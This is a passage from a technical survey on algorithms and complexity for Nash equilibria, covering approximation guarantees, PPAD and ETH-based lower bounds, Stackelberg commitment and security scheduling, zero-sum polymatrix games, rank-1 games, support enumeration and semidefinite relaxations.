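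Supports of fixed size are enough for ε = 1/2, as Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou showed in 2006 with a simple method. Let i be any row, j a best reply to i, and k a best reply to j. Player 2 plays j, and player 1 plays i and k with probability 1/2 each. Player 1 can gain at most 1/2 by deviating, because k is a best reply to j and is played with probability 1/2. Player 2 can also gain at most 1/2, because j is a best reply to i, which player 1 plays with probability 1/2.

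Doing better requires supports that grow with log n. Let A be a table of random 0s and 1s, and let B = 1 − A. If n is large and player 2 uses only a few columns, some row very probably gives player 1 a payoff of 1 in all of them. Likewise, if player 1 uses only a few rows, some column very probably gives player 2 a payoff of 1 in all of them. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so one player earns at most 1/2 and could earn 1 by switching to such a row or column.

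### An algorithm built on the payoff difference

In 2007, Bosse, Byrka and Markakis published a method that solves one linear program and then adjusts the solution. It requires all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1.

1. Solve the matrix game with payoff table A − B, in which each player tries to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. Call the optimal strategies x and y.
2. Work out how much each player could gain in the original game by switching to a best reply. Let g be the larger gain, and suppose it is player 1's (otherwise exchange the players).
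3. If g is at most 0.382, return (x, y).
4. Otherwise let r be player 1's best reply to y, and c player 2's best reply to r. Player 1 plays r. Player 2 plays y with probability 1 − δ and c with probability δ, where δ = (1 − g)/(2 − g).

Step 4 relies on the matrix game. When player 1 switches from x to r, player 1's payoff against y rises by g. Player 1's lead over player 2 can't rise, because x maximises the lead against y. Player 2's payoff must therefore rise by at least g, so y earns player 2 at least g against r. Player 2 would gain at most 1 − g by moving from y to c, and after the mixing in step 4 the remaining gain is at most (1 − δ)(1 − g).

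Player 1's strategy r is a best reply to y, so player 1 can gain by deviating only when player 2 plays c, and the gain is at most δ. The chosen δ makes the limits on both players' gains equal to (1 − g)/(2 − g). When g is more than α = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382, this limit is less than α, because α solves α = (1 − α)/(2 − α) and the limit falls as g rises.

For the running game we divide A by 6 and B by 4. The difference table is (1/4 1/2; 1/3 1/3; −1 1/4), and row 2 with column 1 is an optimal pair. Player 1 could gain 1/6 by switching to row 1. Player 2 earns 0 and could earn 1/2 from column 2, so g = 1/2 and we exchange the players. Player 2 now plays column 2. With δ = 1/3, player 1 plays row 2 with probability 2/3 and row 3, the best reply to column 2, with probability 1/3. Player 2 can't gain by switching. Player 1 earns 8/9 and could earn 1, so the pair is a 1/9-equilibrium.

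Bosse and his coauthors reduced the guarantee to 0.364 by sometimes keeping part of x in player 1's strategy as well.

### From 0.3393 to 0.3095

Also in 2007, Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis reached 0.3393, plus an arbitrarily small amount, by a form of descent. Let f(x, y) be the larger of the two players' possible gains. This function is convex in each player's strategy when the other's is fixed, but not in both together. At each step, a linear program finds the direction in which f falls fastest from the current pair, and the algorithm moves that way until no direction reduces f. The final pair may be far from an equilibrium, but the dual solution of the last linear program supplies a best reply for each player, and mixing these with the final pair gives the guarantee.

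This record stood for fifteen years, until Argyrios Deligkas, Michail Fasoulakis and Markakis refined the second phase and reached 1/3. On some games, each of the two algorithms does no better than its guarantee, so sharper analysis could not have lowered either guarantee. In October 2026, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li 2026) reduced the guarantee to about 0.30954 by keeping the descent and adding new ways of mixing the strategies it produces. OpenAI's Codex proposed the candidate algorithms and developed the proof. Li and Li began their search after Davit Gondauri sent them a preprint with a guarantee of 1/3 − 7.5 · 10⁻⁴⁵.

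In the same month, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) achieved a guarantee below 1/3 for symmetric games, with both players using the same strategy. Under a stricter definition, which requires every strategy in a player's support to be within ε of a best response, the best polynomial-time guarantee is still 1/2.

With more players the guarantees get worse. For k players, polynomial-time algorithms reach 1 − 1/k in general, and 1/2 for three players.

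### A matching lower bound

The sampling method limits the hardness results we can expect for a fixed error ε. If finding an ε-equilibrium of a bimatrix game were PPAD-hard for some fixed ε, the method would solve every problem in PPAD in quasipolynomial time.

This limit does not apply to games with many players, because a short description can specify payoffs for exponentially many combinations of strategies. Rubinstein (2015), in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding an equilibrium to within some small fixed error is PPAD-complete even when each of many players has two strategies and interacts with only three others. Later work found that the exact threshold for two-strategy games on networks is an error of 1/2, which players reach by each tossing a fair coin. Achieving any smaller fixed error is PPAD-hard.

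For two players, Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, used a stronger assumption, the *exponential time hypothesis for PPAD*. Under this hypothesis, END-OF-THE-LINE takes time 2^(Ω̃(n)), where n is the size of the two circuits and the tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than n by factors such as powers of log n. It follows that, for some fixed ε, finding an ε-equilibrium of an N × N game takes time N^((log N)^(1−o(1))). This lower bound matches the running time of the sampling method, apart from the o(1) term.

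The proof turns circuits of size n into a game with N ≈ 2^√n strategies per player. Since log₂ N is about √n, N^(log N) is about 2ⁿ, the time required under the hypothesis. Each strategy can specify only about √n bits of a point with roughly n coordinates. By the birthday paradox, two random lists of about √n coordinates usually overlap. For example, two random lists of 20 days of the year share a day about two times in three. The players' choices can therefore usually be checked against each other.

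Errors in only some coordinates must not make a false solution pass as a real one. Rubinstein therefore encoded the positions along each line with an error-correcting code, whose codewords differ from each other in a constant fraction of their bits. The function then moves points a long way everywhere except near the ends of lines. It was harder to let a player compute any coordinate of the result from only about √n of the others, so Rubinstein attached to each point an encoded proof that the point is valid.

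The theorem holds for some small ε. It is not known whether polynomial-time algorithms can reach the errors between that ε and 0.30954. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) closes the corresponding gap for larger numbers of players. It shows that for every fixed ε below 1, there is a number of players for which computing an ε-equilibrium takes quasipolynomial time under the same hypothesis.

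### The end of the exponential time hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the ordinary *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH) in 1999. It states that, for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn). Many lower bounds in computer science assume it.

In October 2026 OpenAI disproved it with an algorithm that runs in time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), up to polynomial factors, and also counts the solutions. Anthropic followed with its own proof. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI also has a Lean proof with a slightly weaker bound.

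Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. The clauses "a or b" and "b or c" have five solutions. In the second clause, they replace b with (1 − T)b + Tc. They give each clause its usual value of 1 or 0, extended to fractions, and sum the product of the two values over all eight settings of the variables. The total is 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only c, so the problem splits into two separate parts with 3 and 1 solutions, and the total is their product, 3. This value and the slope of −2 give the original count of 5 at T = 0. For large formulas, the algorithm reconstructs a polynomial from its values at several T where the problem nearly splits.

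The speed-up is only asymptotic. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, Dias and Lima calculate that OpenAI's sharpest proof guarantees an improvement over trying all settings of the variables only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

### Which lower bounds survive

The disproof affects results that assume ETH itself. The table sets out the main results on bimatrix games.

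| result | assumption before | assumption now |
|---|---|---|
| the best equilibrium is hard to find | P ≠ NP | the same |
| any equilibrium is hard to find, even with error 1/n | PPAD ≠ P | the same |
| a small fixed error takes quasipolynomial time | ETH for PPAD | the same |
| the exponent must grow like 1/ε² as ε shrinks | ETH for PPAD and PCP for PPAD | ETH for PPAD |
| a small fixed error with nearly the best total payoff takes quasipolynomial time | ETH | false, needs a replacement |

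Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein proved the last result in 2015. Their reduction is still valid and shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^√n time. The new algorithms are much slower than that. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which they prove equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. This hypothesis is consistent with the new algorithms and would still rule out a polynomial-time method for nearly best equilibria. Many other bounds also hold under it with a slightly smaller exponent. For example, the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out colouring a graph with three colours in time 2^(n^(1−ε)), where ETH ruled out 2^(o(n)).

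The exponential time hypothesis for PPAD concerns a different problem, END-OF-THE-LINE, which always has a solution. As far as anyone knows, a fast algorithm for this problem would not give one for 3-SAT. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for END-OF-THE-LINE, however, because a formula of proportional size can express the conditions for a solution. The new algorithms therefore speed up END-OF-THE-LINE as well, but they reduce the exponent only by a factor smaller than a power of log n. Deng and colleagues point out that the tilde in the original hypothesis already allows for such factors, so the new algorithms don't contradict it or undermine Rubinstein's lower bound, which assumes it.

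The fourth row of the table comes from Golowich's *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026). For errors that shrink as the game grows, but more slowly than 1/√N, he proved that the sampling method's exponent of (log N)/ε² is essentially the best possible. Earlier reductions gave a lower bound of only (log N)/ε. He also proved a similar bound for free games, in which two cooperating players answer independent questions from a referee. That bound assumes ordinary ETH, so it is no longer supported. However, the proof uses ETH only to exclude running times of the form 2^(m^(1−η)) for an intermediate problem. The Satisfiability Hypothesis excludes similar running times for 3-SAT, which may be enough to rebuild the proof.

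Golowich's bound for equilibria also used the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein introduced in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015). In terms of games, it states that for some positive constants δ and ε, it is PPAD-hard to find strategies for many players such that all but a fraction δ of them can gain at most ε by switching strategy. The three authors had hoped to derive the quasipolynomial bound for bimatrix games from the conjecture, but Rubinstein's 2016 proof didn't need it. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, by Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026), reports that the conjecture was still open in April 2026. It also shows that the conjecture is equivalent to the hardness of a problem about markets in which every buyer gets a nearly optimal bundle of goods.

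The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists OpenAI's later proof of the conjecture as a quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD. *Quasilinear* means the reduction lengthens a problem of size n only to about n times a power of log n. If the length grew to m = n², a lower bound of 2ⁿ would weaken to 2^√m. A quasilinear reduction almost preserves the lower bound in the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, so Golowich's bound for equilibria now follows from that hypothesis alone.

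The exponential time hypothesis for PPAD does not follow from the PCP theorem. The main evidence for it is that any method that only runs the circuits S and P, without examining how they work, needs exponentially many runs. A method for 3-SAT that only tests settings of the variables also needs exponentially many tests. Some 3-SAT algorithms are faster than testing every setting because they use the structure of the formula, and nobody has shown that a much faster method for PPAD couldn't use the structure of S and P in a similar way.

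## General-sum games that linear programs do solve (2006 onwards)

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a bimatrix game is PPAD-hard when the payoffs are arbitrary and the players choose at the same time. The problem becomes easy if one player chooses first and the other sees the choice. Linear programs also solve some simultaneous games whose payoffs cancel in some way.

### Committing to a strategy

Suppose player 1, the *leader*, announces a mixed strategy, and player 2, the *follower*, picks a best reply to it. The follower knows the leader's probabilities but not which row the leader will draw. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in the 1930s studied a firm that fixes its output before its rival does.

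The follower always has a pure best reply, so the leader can consider the columns one at a time. For column j, the leader looks for the best strategy that makes the follower choose j:

maximise x₁A₁ⱼ + x₂A₂ⱼ + … subject to x₁B₁ⱼ + x₂B₂ⱼ + … ≥ x₁B₁ₖ + x₂B₂ₖ + … for every column k, where x is a mixed strategy.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that solving this program for every column and keeping the best result gives the leader's optimal strategy in polynomial time. Some programs may have no solution, because some columns are never a best reply. The leader's strategy x need not be a best reply to the follower's choice, so the programs contain no products of unknowns.

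In the running game, column 1 is a best reply if x₁ + 4x₃ ≥ 2x₂ + 3x₃, which simplifies to x₂ ≤ 1/3. The leader then earns 3x₁ + 2x₂, which is at most 3, by playing row 1. Column 2 is a best reply if x₂ ≥ 1/3. The leader then earns 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃, which is at most 17/3, by playing x = (0, 1/3, 2/3). Since 17/3 is more than 3, the leader commits to this x.

Player 1 uses the same strategy in the third Nash equilibrium but earns only 4, because player 2 mixes the two columns. The commitment leaves player 2 indifferent, and the linear program assumes that player 2 then chooses the column the leader prefers. The leader can avoid relying on this by playing row 2 with probability 0.34 and row 3 with probability 0.66. Column 2 is then strictly better for player 2, and the leader earns 5.66. Ties are harder to handle with several followers. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games*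 covers followers who break ties for or against the leader, since in real applications they are unlikely to favour the leader.

The commitment has to be binding. Player 1 would earn even more, 6, by playing row 3 against column 2, but if player 2 suspected that switch, column 1 would be the better reply. In a matrix game, committing gains nothing, because the leader's best payoff is the highest she can guarantee, which is the value of the game.

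The separate programs also merge into one. Its variables pᵢⱼ are the probabilities of row i and column j. It keeps only player 2's incentive constraints from the linear program for correlated equilibria, and it maximises player 1's payoff. Any solution is a mixture of strategies for player 1, one for each column with positive probability, and each strategy makes its column a best reply. Player 1's payoff is the average of the payoffs from these strategies, so the best of them alone does at least as well. As *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* points out, this gives an easy proof of a theorem by von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, that the leader earns at least as much as in any correlated equilibrium. The theorem follows because dropping player 1's incentive constraints can only raise the maximum. In the running game, the correlated equilibrium that splits the greatest total payoff differently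 gives player 1 14/3, which is 1 less than commitment gives.

The method becomes impractical if the leader doesn't know the follower's payoffs. With ten possible types of follower and ten columns for each, the leader would have to solve a linear program for every combination of replies, or 10¹⁰ programs. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best commitment is NP-hard in this case, and also in games with three players.

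### Security schedules

An airport's police can't guard every place all the time, and an attacker can watch them before choosing a target, so the police resemble a leader. In August 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began to use ARMOR, software from Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California, to randomise its road checkpoints and dog patrols. ARMOR allowed for several types of attacker and used a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The US Federal Air Marshal Service and the US Coast Guard later adopted related software, the Coast Guard starting with its patrols in Boston.

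Small linear programs can compute such schedules even when the number of pure strategies is enormous. Ten patrols can be assigned to 100 targets in about 17 trillion ways. But if any patrol can go to any target, the payoffs depend only on the probability that each target is covered. These 100 probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 10, and every such list is a weighted average of pure assignments. The leader solves one linear program, with 100 variables, for each target that the attacker might choose. Air marshals fly round trips, which limits the combinations of flights they can cover and makes the problem harder.

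It is difficult to measure whether the schedules work. In Boston, the developers compared the program's schedules with earlier ones made by people, and a team acting as attackers assessed the patrols. These tests can show that the patrols became harder to predict, but not how many attacks they prevented, because attacks are rare and deterred attacks aren't observed. Arrests at checkpoints are ambiguous too, since a better schedule may catch more offenders or keep them away. Simulations usually take the model's payoffs as given, but these are experts' guesses about what an attacker wants.

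### Networks whose payoffs add up to zero

With three players, zero-sum payoffs alone don't make a game easier to solve. Adding a third player who has no choices and receives −(Aᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ) turns any bimatrix game (A, B) into a zero-sum game with the same equilibria, so three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard as bimatrix games.

The third player's payoff here depends on the row and column jointly. A *polymatrix game* excludes this. Each player plays separate two-player games with some of the others, uses the same strategy in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. Cai, Candogan and colleagues, in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (2016), proved that a linear program finds an equilibrium if the payoffs of all players always add up to 0. The program has a variable wᵢ for each player i:

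minimise w₁ + w₂ + … subject to wᵢ ≥ player i's expected payoff from s, for every player i and every pure strategy s of that player.

The other unknowns are the players' mixed strategies. The constraints are linear because the payoff from a pure strategy is a sum of terms that each involve only one opponent's probabilities. Each wᵢ is at least player i's best-reply payoff, which is at least player i's current payoff. The current payoffs add up to 0, so the objective is at least 0, and it equals 0 exactly when everyone is playing a best reply. This is Mangasarian and Stone's quadratic program extended to many players, with a product term that is always 0.

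Nash's theorem implies that the minimum is 0, but this also follows from duality alone. The dual maximises the sum of numbers vⱼ over the players' strategies, where vⱼ is at most the total that player j's neighbours earn against j, whichever pure strategy j plays. If all players use the strategies from a dual solution, these totals add up to 0 over all j, so the dual value is at most 0. The primal value is at least 0 and the two values are equal, so both are 0.

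For example, suppose player a always shows heads, while b and c each choose heads or tails. Player a wins 1 from b if their coins match and loses 1 otherwise, and b plays the same game against c, with b winning if they match. Let β and γ be the probabilities that b and c show heads. The linear program minimises w_a + w_b + w_c subject to

- w_a ≥ 2β − 1;
- w_b ≥ 2γ − 2 and w_b ≥ 2 − 2γ;
- w_c ≥ 1 − 2β and w_c ≥ 2β − 1.

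The sum is 0 exactly when γ = 1 and β is at most 1/2. Player a's payoff ranges from −1 to 0 over these equilibria, and c's from 1 to 0, so the players no longer have a unique value. Player c's safest strategy is to toss the coin, which guarantees 0, but c never tosses it in equilibrium.

Equilibria are also no longer interchangeable. For example, suppose three players sit in a circle, and each wants to match the next player and differ from the previous one. Everyone showing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone showing tails. If one player takes tails from the second equilibrium while the others keep heads, the player before them gets −2 and could get 2 by switching. The set of equilibria is still convex, because it is the solution set of a linear program.

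In a zero-sum polymatrix game, as in a matrix game, the players in a coarse correlated equilibrium would form a Nash equilibrium if they each chose their strategies independently, with the same overall frequencies. Payoffs depend on the other players only through these frequencies, so nobody could earn more from a fixed strategy than they earned in the coarse correlated equilibrium. Those earnings add up to 0, so together with the frequencies they solve the linear program, which makes the frequencies a Nash equilibrium. Regret-based learning therefore leads to Nash equilibria in these games. With n players, the frequencies of a coarse correlated equilibrium with error ε form an nε-equilibrium, according to *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023).

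The two-player games in the network don't have to be zero-sum. Cai and colleagues describe evaders who each pick an exit and inspectors who each check one exit in their own area. An inspector wins 1 for each evader caught, and an evader who escapes wins 1. The players' payoffs always add up to the number of evaders, so subtracting that number from one player's payoff makes the whole game zero-sum. But the payoffs of a single inspector and a single evader don't have a constant sum, because the evader may use an exit in another inspector's area.

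Checking the total payoff for every combination of strategies would take exponential time, but it is enough to check that no player can change the total by switching strategy. The change is a linear function of the other players' probabilities, so a linear program finds the largest change for each switch.

### When the sum of the payoff tables has rank 1

Ravi Kannan and Thorsten Theobald proposed measuring how far a bimatrix game is from a matrix game by the *rank* of A + B. The rank of a table is the smallest number of tables with entries of the form aᵢbⱼ that add up to it, where aᵢ depends only on the row and bⱼ only on the column. A table of zeros has rank 0. Kannan and Theobald found an algorithm for ε-equilibria whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε for any fixed rank.

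Adsul, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Rank-1 Bimatrix Games*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for an exact equilibrium of a rank-1 game. Against x, column j earns player 2

−(Aᵀx)ⱼ + (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …)bⱼ.

The only difference from a matrix game is the number in brackets, which is the same for every column. If we knew its value λ, player 2's payoffs would be −A with λbⱼ added to every entry of column j. Subtracting λbⱼ from column j of A doesn't affect which rows are best replies, since it changes player 1's payoff by the same amount in every row. This gives a matrix game for each value of λ, and the equilibria of the rank-1 game are the equilibria of these matrix games in which player 1's strategy satisfies a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … = λ.

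In the running game, A + B = (4 3; 2 7; 4 9), which has rank 2. We can add a constant to a column of A or to a row of B without changing any best reply. Adding 5 to column 1 of A and subtracting 3, 7 and 9 from the rows of B gives A = (8 3; 7 5; 5 6) and B = (−2 −3; −7 −5; −5 −6). Their sum is (6 0; 0 0; 0 0), which has rank 1 with a = (6, 0, 0) and b = (1, 0). The same adjustment works for every game with two columns. We now look for a λ between 0 and 6 such that 6x₁ = λ.

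| λ | player 2's strategy | x₁ | 6x₁ = λ at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | (1/3, 2/3) | 0 | λ = 0 |
| 2 to 5 | (2/3, 1/3) | (λ − 2)/3 | λ = 4 |
| 5 to 6 | (1, 0) | 1 | λ = 6 |

The three solutions are the three equilibria. We can find one without making the whole table by repeatedly halving the interval. At λ = 3, the matrix game has x₁ = 1/3, so 6x₁ = 2, which is below λ. At λ = 0, 6x₁ can't be below λ, so there must be a solution in between. One linear program shows that the current row of the table has no solution below λ = 3, and another shows that the row begins at λ = 2, so the search continues between 0 and 2. The next midpoint is λ = 1, and a linear program finds the solution λ = 0 in the same row, which gives x = (0, 1/3, 2/3).

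In general the table can have exponentially many rows, but the values of λ that separate them are fractions with a limited number of digits, so they can't be too close together. After polynomially many halvings, the interval contains at most one of them, and a linear program finds the exact solution. In *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (2018), Adsul, Garg and colleagues also follow the table from end to end to find all equilibria, even in degenerate games. A rank-1 game with n strategies per player can have 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, so finding them all can take exponentially long. The example answers a question that Kannan and Theobald asked, according to *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria* (2012). *Bilinear Games* (2011) extends the rank-1 method to games whose strategy sets are polytopes, as in the sequence form.

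The search relies on each λ giving a matrix game, because the solutions of these games form a single connected path along which λ never decreases. If A + B has rank 2, fixing one such parameter leaves a rank-1 game, which can have several separate equilibria. Adsul and colleagues give a 2 × 2 example in which the only correct value is λ = −3, but each game with λ between −4 and 0 has three equilibria. If the solver returns an unsuitable one at λ = −1/2, the search discards the half of the interval that contains −3.

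If we instead fixed two numbers at once, we would get a matrix game again, but we would have to find a fixed point in two dimensions, where halving doesn't work. Ruta Mehta proved that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every fixed rank of 3 or more, and Chen and Paparas announced a proof for rank 2 in 2019. These results are consistent with Kannan and Theobald's algorithm, which finds approximate equilibria.

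### Guessing the supports

A linear program can also help with a bimatrix game that has no special structure. As in the search for approximate equilibria with small supports, we can guess which rows S and which columns T the players use and find the probabilities with a linear program. For an exact equilibrium, all rows in S must earn the same payoff and no other row may earn more, and likewise for the columns. The difficulty is the number of guesses, since a 300 × 300 game has 90,000 pairs of supports of size 1 and about two billion of size 2.

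Porter, Nudelman and Shoham (2005), in *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium*, try supports of equal size first, starting with the smallest. After choosing S, they discard every column that is worse than some other column against all rows in S. They also discard S if one of its rows is worse than another row against all remaining columns. In the running game, if S contains only row 2, column 1 earns player 2 less than column 2 and is discarded. Row 2 earns less than row 3 against column 2, so they discard S without solving a linear program.

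Porter and colleagues compared this search with Gambit's Lemke–Howson program on 300 × 300 games of many kinds, with a limit of 30 minutes per game. The search had a shorter median time on every kind of game and solved fewer games than Lemke–Howson on only one kind. On random games it solved every instance up to 1000 × 1000, while Lemke–Howson solved none above 600 × 600. The search used a faster linear programming library, but they judge that this can't explain the whole gap. More importantly, many of the test games have a pure equilibrium, which the search finds at once. The results therefore reflect the games that researchers usually study as much as the algorithm.

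The hardest games were those in which the players' payoffs tend to move in opposite directions. Neither program solved any game with a correlation of −0.9. Such games have few equilibria, and these tend to use about half of each player's strategies. More supports have that size than any other. When the correlation is exactly −1, B = −A and one linear program solves the game.

Sandholm, Andrew Gilpin and Conitzer published a mixed-integer program in 2005 that leaves the guessing to a general solver. Each pure strategy has a switch that is 0 or 1. In the running game, the switch bᵢ for row i appears in two inequalities:

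xᵢ ≤ 1 − bᵢ and u − (Ay)ᵢ ≤ 6bᵢ.

If bᵢ = 1, the row has probability 0 and may earn less than u. If bᵢ = 0, the row must be a best reply. The 6 is the largest difference between any two of player 1's payoffs. The five switches have 32 settings, of which exactly three allow a solution. Like the EEE algorithm, the solver branches on one switch at a time instead of trying every setting, using linear programs in which the undecided switches may take any value between 0 and 1.

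On the standard test games, the mixed-integer program was faster than Lemke–Howson but slower than the support search by Porter and colleagues. Its inventors then generated games whose equilibria all have medium-sized supports, and on these it was much faster than the support search but slower than Lemke–Howson. Unlike the other two methods, it can optimise an objective over the equilibria. For example, maximising u + v finds the Nash equilibrium with the greatest total payoff. Finding that equilibrium is NP-hard, so the number of branches can grow exponentially.

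With three or more players, the equations still contain products of probabilities after the supports are fixed. One recent approach passes these products directly to a nonlinear solver. In its developers' tests on multiplayer games, it was faster than every Gambit method they tried, but their mixed-integer versions did no better than existing algorithms.

### Semidefinite relaxations

The products can also become unknowns, as in the linear program for correlated equilibria. Amir Ali Ahmadi and Jeffrey Zhang list the probabilities of both players in one vector z and replace each product zᵢzⱼ with an entry Zᵢⱼ of a symmetric table Z. The equilibrium conditions are linear in z and Z, but the requirement that Zᵢⱼ = zᵢzⱼ is not convex. They relax it to the condition that Z − zzᵀ is *positive semidefinite*, meaning that wᵀ(Z − zzᵀ)w ≥ 0 for every vector w. The permitted points then form a convex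 set with a curved boundary, and interior-point methods can optimise over it.

If the solver returns a Z of rank 1, z is an exact Nash equilibrium. Ahmadi and Zhang proved that this always happens in zero-sum games. A Z of rank 2 gives an ε-equilibrium with ε = 5/11, or 1/3 if the game is symmetric. Descent methods have a better worst-case guarantee, 0.30954 for every bimatrix game, but the relaxation's errors were often close to 0 in Ahmadi and Zhang's experiments. The relaxation also gives an upper bound on the total payoff in any Nash equilibrium, because every equilibrium is feasible in it.
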